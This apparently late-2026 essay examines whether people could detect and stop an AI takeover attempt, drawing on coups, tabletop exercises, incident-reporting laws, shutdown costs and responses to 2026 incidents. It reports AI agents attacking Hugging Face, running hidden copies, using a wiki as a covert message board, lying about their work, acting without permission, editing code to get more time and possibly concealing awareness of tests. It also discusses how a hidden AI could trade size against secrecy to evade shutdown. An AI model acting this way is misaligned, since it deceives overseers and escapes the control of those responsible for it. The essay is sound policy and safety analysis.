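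Outside forces can also determine whether a coup fails. An attempt in Benin in late 2025 failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to ADF Magazine. In Niger on 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours before the government said it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Russian forces intervened there too, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). In both countries the plotters were able to act openly, but armed opponents were ready to confront them within hours.

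AI agents might stay united more easily than army officers do. Copies of one model may need little persuading, and people could not end the attempt by arresting its leader. But the agents would still depend on the people who run power stations, networks and data centres, and these people could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers have done. They would be less likely to refuse if they didn't know whom they were working for, or if they believed the agents had already won.

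Rulers have had hundreds of coups to learn from, and many maintain rival armed forces so that no single commander controls all the troops. Using one developer's models to monitor another's would follow the same principle, but AI companies have no past takeover attempts to learn from.

### The attacks that nobody remembers

An AI takeover attempt could combine Slammer's speed, the SolarWinds hackers' skill at planning and Covid-19's ability to multiply without visible signs. No past case shows how people would cope with all of these at once, because Slammer could not plan, the hackers could not copy themselves, and Covid-19 had no aims.

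Historians and investigators also write much more about failures than about successes. Pearl Harbor led to several official inquiries and many books. If the radar officer had raised the alarm and American fighters had intercepted the Japanese planes, far fewer people would now study the warning. A list of famous cases therefore makes people look less vigilant than they are, and we can't use it to estimate the probability that they would stop the next attack.

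In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to some test machines took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a small free program that many Linux computers rely on. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program. Freund published his discovery before the tainted version had reached most of those computers. He would probably have missed the back door if it had run a little faster, and nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed.

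## Emergency exercises and plans for shutting down AI systems

Andres Freund traced the XZ Utils back door and warned others without an emergency plan. Stopping AI agents that had spread across several companies or countries would take many more people, who would have to agree quickly on what was happening. A few organisations have rehearsed this in tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials and discuss how to respond to an invented emergency.

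### Rehearsing a loss of control at an AI laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the April exercise, held alongside a Washington symposium for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They began with ambiguous intelligence that a laboratory might have lost control of a system, and later learned of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI.

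The players struggled to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how strongly to respond, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The Institute for Security and Technology concluded from the two exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind what current models can do. Role-play is weak evidence about monitoring, since nobody was monitoring a real model. It is better evidence for a narrower finding in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) that people poorly understand what a loss of control would lead to.

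To help close that gap, they proposed a warning scale similar to Britain's terrorism threat levels. It tracks seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Warning behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
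| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more warning behaviours together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and harm at scale |

People can still disagree about how to rate an incident on the scale. The institute rated the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2, although it identified three of the seven behaviours in the attack on an open-source project during AISI's tests. Two behaviours together can be enough for Level 3, so a responder could have defended either rating. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be running at scale. A government that waited until then to plan a shutdown would probably be too late.

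### Exercises in which the danger has already spread

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each, between 11 and 14 people spent two hours playing the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

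The players could not settle on a response before they knew the cause. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If rogue AI agents were responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players thought the United States could not do both, so a wrong guess could turn it against a country whose help it needed. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

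After learning about the agents, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They had no list of which infrastructure to unplug first. The government would need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad, to shut down particular robots or vehicles. In one run, players noted that the agents had probably compromised the communications responders would use to organise. Every group wanted a back channel to China that officials had set up before the crisis.

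*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The exercises were about misuse, but some of the same problems could slow the response to a takeover. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They were less willing to act against the developer because the government had publicly backed and funded it, so acting meant admitting a failure.

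In another exercise, players agreed to shut down a rogue AI but ran out of time. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post by one of the players, describes a Washington exercise that used the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally. This took a few months in the game, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost.

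AI companies have also been planning for worst-case scenarios, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) describes the plans as rehearsals for a public and political backlash, most likely after a major cyberattack. These rehearsals are useful preparation for public anger, but they give staff little practice at finding a hidden agent.

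### What a tabletop exercise can show

Exercises are good at revealing what people lack. A single run can show that none of the participants knows who can order a data centre to close. Smith and colleagues use their exercises to find out which information, abilities and plans officials would want. They hope to run the scenario again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, to see how much that helps.

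An exercise cannot show how often people would stop a real takeover attempt, because its designers choose what the AI can do and how quickly events unfold. In Robot Insurgency, the script gave players the correct explanation after a week. Real investigators might need a day or six months, and might get it wrong. The agents had also spread before the players met, so the players could not catch them early. The defeat in the *AI 2027* exercise depended on the players' judgement that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre everyone else, and the exercise did not test that judgement.

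Players may also be more willing to act than real officials, because shutting down an imaginary network has no consequences, while a minister who shut down a real one would soon face complaints from banks and hospitals. But real officials would have staff and more than two hours, so they might find options that the players missed.

### How a government would find out

The first to notice a takeover attempt might be a company's security staff, as in the summer of 2026, or a cloud provider or bank. Governments would often depend on these organisations to tell them. The players in RAND's American exercises expected to need information from the owners of affected networks, much as the European officials had to rely on the developer.

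*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect an AI emergency. In its scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its research, which speeds up about tenfold, and then loses control of the model. Some employees worry beforehand but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, inspectors inside the companies, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommended regular drills and agreed triggers for emergency plans.

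The US government was at an early stage of preparing in June 2024, when its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first exercise on AI security incidents. Participants came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the four-hour session helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies in an emergency. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise and plans for a playbook on working together during AI security incidents.

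Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This reporting duty can apply to models used only inside a company, and the largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

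However, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The forty stray copies on the abandoned cloud account would probably not qualify as long as they hurt nobody. The software company that ran them would have no duty to report them anyway, because another company developed the model.

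The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice allows two days for a first report on serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 days for some other harms. The Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and it is less clear whether it covers a research model that never leaves the company, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

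New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much of California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that California's law and the EU code both mention loss of control, but that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of the term.

Shorter reporting deadlines help because an agent whose copies double every week would have about 4.4 times as many after 15 days, but only about 1.3 times as many after 72 hours. But under California's and New York's laws, the deadline runs only from when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one occurred, so neither law requires a report about an agent that nobody has noticed.

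### Why stopping gets more expensive

While an agent is confined to one test run, an employee can end the run and lose only the work in progress. Withdrawing a model is harder because the developer has to find every copy it runs and cut off any customers using it. In July 2026, OpenAI took ten days to find every version of its research models. Nobody can withdraw a model that anyone can download. Halfway through, the European exercises introduced a downloadable rival to FlowGPT, and the officials could no longer control the danger by pressuring one developer.

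If agents are running on rented machines, a cloud provider can close their accounts without disturbing other customers. But if it can't tell which accounts they are using, it may have to isolate a whole data centre, including machines that handle hospital records or company payrolls. Cutting the mains electricity may not be enough, because large data centres usually have backup generators.

Once copies of an AI are running in several countries, governments have to act together, or copies left running in one country can restart the attempt. The officials in the European exercises found international negotiations too slow during a crisis.

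As the price rises, people need stronger evidence before stopping a system is worthwhile:

lowest probability that justifies stopping = cost of stopping ÷ harm prevented if the danger is real

Suppose that stopping a real attack would prevent $10 billion of damage. With invented costs, the formula gives:

| Action | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| End one test run | $10,000 | 1 in a million |
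| Withdraw a popular model for a day | $100 million | 1% |
| Shut down a large group of data centres for several days | $3 billion | 30% |

On these figures, a vague suspicion is enough to justify ending a test run but not shutting down the data centres. If investigators wait for better evidence, the agents may spread until the cheaper options no longer work. A takeover could do far more than $10 billion of harm, which would justify acting on much weaker evidence. But an official who shut down data centres whenever there was a 1 per cent chance of danger would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and would probably soon lose the power to do so.

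Even if the agents don't spread, shutting down an AI system does more harm when people depend on it, as it would at a hospital group that could not run its wards without one. The people responding to an attack may also need AI, as Hugging Face's investigators did. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, some players expected to need AI to defend against attacks by AI, so a blanket shutdown could also disable the defence.

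### RAND's study of global countermeasures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers a much later stage, when a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer looked for options the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, an ordinary building with metal siding and no windows could weaken the pulse tenfold, and nobody knows how many computers would fail. The pulses might do more damage to the power grids that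 people need to survive than to the computers. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself or coordinating. People find websites through the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. This system depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Shutting down all 13 would make most lookups fail after about a day, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses directly. The government could instead disconnect the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points, where networks meet, and key undersea cables. This would probably disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites could still carry some. None of these measures would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, and people would have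 to hunt for it without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, though still highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But if they restricted the hunter tightly, it might lose, and if they gave it more freedom, they might lose control of it as well.

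Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable, so it is essential to prevent such a crisis and coordinate in advance. These doubts apply much less to an early takeover attempt. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and expects them to work better when people can identify specific targets.

### Power, chips and human upkeep

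Vermeer also assumes that the rogue AI can survive without human maintainers, but today's AI systems still depend on people for electricity and repairs. This dependence supports the argument that people will always be able to stop AI by withholding these. How quickly that would work depends on what they withhold. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. Without fuel deliveries and staff, many power stations would stop much sooner, perhaps within days or weeks.

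Cutting off electricity is a much faster way to control an AI than withholding repairs, but the same grid also supplies homes, hospitals and water pumps. To cut an AI's power without harming themselves, people need to know where it is running. A large data centre is easy to find because it can use as much electricity as a town. A few copies on ordinary servers are much easier to hide, but they have far less computing power.

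An AI system trying to take over would therefore have to trade size against secrecy. This gives people a real advantage, especially over systems that need a lot of computing power to plan well. The players in the *AI 2027* exercise thought a superintelligence could start from a few hidden computers and still gain power by hacking or by manipulating people. This would be harder for a less capable system.

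## What companies and governments did after the 2026 warnings

People can stop AI systems only if somebody is willing to accept the harm and disruption that stopping them causes. Companies and governments got a clear warning on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and have had about four and a half months to act on it. Their response is evidence of how readily people change plans and laws after a scare. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave during an attack, when they might move much faster, as the AI Security Institute's staff did in July.

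### Two predictions about warnings

Optimists expect a clear incident to bring a strong response. Astral Codex Ten takes a gloomier version of this view, arguing that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, but that they do start paying attention then, which should give humanity a few extra chances. The blog doesn't expect this to work against a real superintelligence, which would try not to give a warning.

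Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book, they accept that a warning might shock the world into action, but think it more likely that no such event will come, that it will come too late, or that people will respond in a confused way. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the first person to raise any alarm about AI is the most easily alarmed, so the alarm comes too early and others correctly dismiss it. The same alarm is then hard to raise again once the technology has improved, because people have learned not to take it seriously.

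One of their examples is an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana AI, which tried to modify its own code to give itself more time for an assignment. They argue that people had said they would treat such behaviour as a warning sign, but that the world did nothing when it happened.

In August 2026, some researchers who want to halt frontier AI development listed the conditions a warning would have to meet to lead to effective action. It has to come early enough, happen suddenly, be vivid, and surprise the people whose minds need to change. Those people have to blame AI for it and decide they want less AI development rather than more. A workable policy also has to be ready. The researchers thought it quite plausible that no event would meet all these conditions.

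The attack on Hugging Face met some of these conditions. It came while people could still stop the agents, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. But it was not very vivid. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, fuel ran short across the south-eastern United States and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The attack on Hugging Face disrupted daily life even less.

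The public did become worried, though. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, cites a 14 September YouGov poll in which half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll can't show how much of that concern came from the incidents.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first measures. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Work resumed under stricter isolation and much wider monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing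 power as the work it checks.

These were expensive changes in practice. Pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders can't have been the main reason for OpenAI's slowdown. The technology news site TechSpot pointed out that he had told AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate little more than a week before OpenAI announced the slowdown, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in late July that the company had paused training.

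The pause was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company restarted the large training run on 28 August, 38 days after its first public statement. It also cleared a new model, GPT-6 Astra, for release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed Astra in August for extra tests and released it to a limited group on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

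OpenAI had evidence that its training had improved. It gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement unless Astra recognised that it was being tested. That possibility is hard to dismiss because OpenAI admits that Astra is better at hiding, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported.

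OpenAI made its clearest sacrifice on 28 September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done. It also acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

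OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Epoch AI had published its tests of that model by the 17th, seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had also launched three other models in September. The cancellation shows that OpenAI is willing to give up a nearly finished product, but not that it is willing to fall behind its competitors for long.

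A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally, where a takeover attempt could begin. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, a less conspicuous change that may matter more than cancelling a release.

Anthropic saw less need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought it could avoid a pause by following the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were slowing some releases or giving new models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered OpenAI's pause a good sign. She thought companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than observe a fixed delay. That is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether five weeks was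 enough.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

A company that slows down alone may achieve little. Astral Codex Ten estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, because its researchers and computing power would probably go to competitors. Employees of AI companies made a similar point in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later almost 1,400. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

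The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it acknowledges that these tools don't exist. So the incidents came before a workable policy was ready. The letter may not have been a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't mention the attack and appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so its organisers had probably started work earlier.

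Astral Codex Ten still considers the letter a major step because it made a slowdown respectable to discuss and showed employees that their bosses would tolerate the idea. Soares dismissed it as too little, too late. OpenAI has since promised to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop.

On 27 August more than 100 companies signed a non-binding pledge to work together on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. Researchers who want a halt had worried about a similar response, in which people react to a frightening use of AI by using more AI for protection. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Relying on AI for defence may well be necessary, but it makes people more dependent on the systems they are trying to control.

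Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman agreed. By late November Amodei had turned the idea into proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. The proposals include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- independent evaluators inside AI companies;
- government power to block risky training;
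- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, even a 90-day wait would be shorter than one doubling. The wait would give evaluators some time with each model but would not hold back progress for long.

The proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company wants rules to protect it from competitors. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes investors making the same complaint about earlier talk of a slowdown, which some saw as a threat to open-source AI. The complaint is partly fair, because a rich company can afford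 heavy monitoring more easily than a small one, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be needed. The proposals also disappoint people who want development to stop, because Amodei opposes a general pause.

Chatbot subscribers have sued the companies over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued five developers in November, but to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

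### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), from the Associated Press, reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

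The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that what OpenAI told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. But employees are often the first who can notice that something is wrong with a model. If they believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, outsiders will hear fewer warnings, even if the company had good grounds in these three cases.

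### Questions, bills and a president's changing tone

Thirty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. Casar called the reply "insufficient" and demanded full answers by 15 September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a Senate investigation on 10 September and called OpenAI reckless for continuing its tests after it knew the environment was compromised.

They had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had decided for itself how much to disclose. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI's account also had gaps. On 4 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it as another message board. A week later OpenAI confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, but said the agents involved had carried out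 only "benign tasks".

Sanders and Casar also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules. The bill has not become law. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning the midterm elections. Casar wants to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders repeated the call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority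 in each house.

Trump's view has been hard to predict; his tone has softened, but he has not endorsed a binding rule. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he created a task force under his intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

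### The European Union's investigation

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, and can fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

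By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open before the end of the month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Europe's main AI law, the AI Act, may not apply to these incidents because it exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about how far the law reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will not cover the stage at which companies run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

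California's law also predates the incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

### Declarations without deadlines

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts would have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same agents separately for days. But without the two leading AI powers, the Paris Call can't coordinate a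 shutdown across the countries where most frontier models run.

Other leaders have called for new international agreements. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham has indicated that he wants these international principles before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for other countries could delay rules that Britain can make alone.

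### Did anyone stop, and did AI development slow?

| Response | Days after 21 July | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | About a week or less | Stopped that work for two weeks |
| AI employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | 7 | Binds nobody |
| House Democrats question OpenAI | 20 | Produced a reply that Casar called insufficient |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 69 | Stopped one release |
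| EU requests for information become public | 85 | Both companies replied |
| Countries and companies sign the Paris Call | 111 | Sets no deadlines |
| Congress passes a law in response | Not by day 137 | None |

Only OpenAI's own decisions clearly stopped any risky activity. The company acted quickly, but it could also reverse those decisions without anyone's permission, and it did so when it judged its safeguards ready. No government ordered the training run to stop or had to approve its restart.

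It is less clear whether AI development slowed, but any slowdown was too small to give people much more time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are delaying its releases, which is believable given the cost of its monitoring, so progress might have been faster without them. But in November METR still found that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.4-fold between 21 July and 5 December.

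### Too early to judge, or already too slow?

Less than five months is a short time to pass new laws. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress took 22 months to enact its main financial reforms, although the crisis had cost millions of people their jobs. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation only on 26 August 2026. Americans elected a new Congress in November, but it has not yet met. Hugging Face and its customers also suffered no major damage, so a mild response doesn't show that people would respond mildly to something worse. An optimist could add that the companies' leaders and many politicians now discuss slowing AI development, which few of them did a year ago.

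However, governments have acted faster when harm was obvious and they already had the power to act. About three weeks after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Fallout had already reached much of Europe, which made agreement easier, and an international nuclear agency already existed. AI has no equivalent agency, so governments would have to start earlier to reach an agreement as soon after an accident.

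They may not have that long. In late August, Cotra expected frontier agents to be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Guterres's deadline falls about nine months after that. Cotra's estimate could easily be wrong, and agents capable of a rogue deployment might not attempt one. But even if the estimate is far too early, AI is improving quickly. If Congress took as long to pass a law as it did after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and METR's trend continued, AI models would be completing tasks about 70 times as long by the time the law passed.

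The response so far doesn't fully match either prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares said people had ignored earlier warnings, but people did not ignore this one, and one company gave up valuable work because of it. However, new incidents keep emerging, including attacks by AI agents on a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. If people get used to such reports before the rules change, they may take the next serious incident less seriously than the first.
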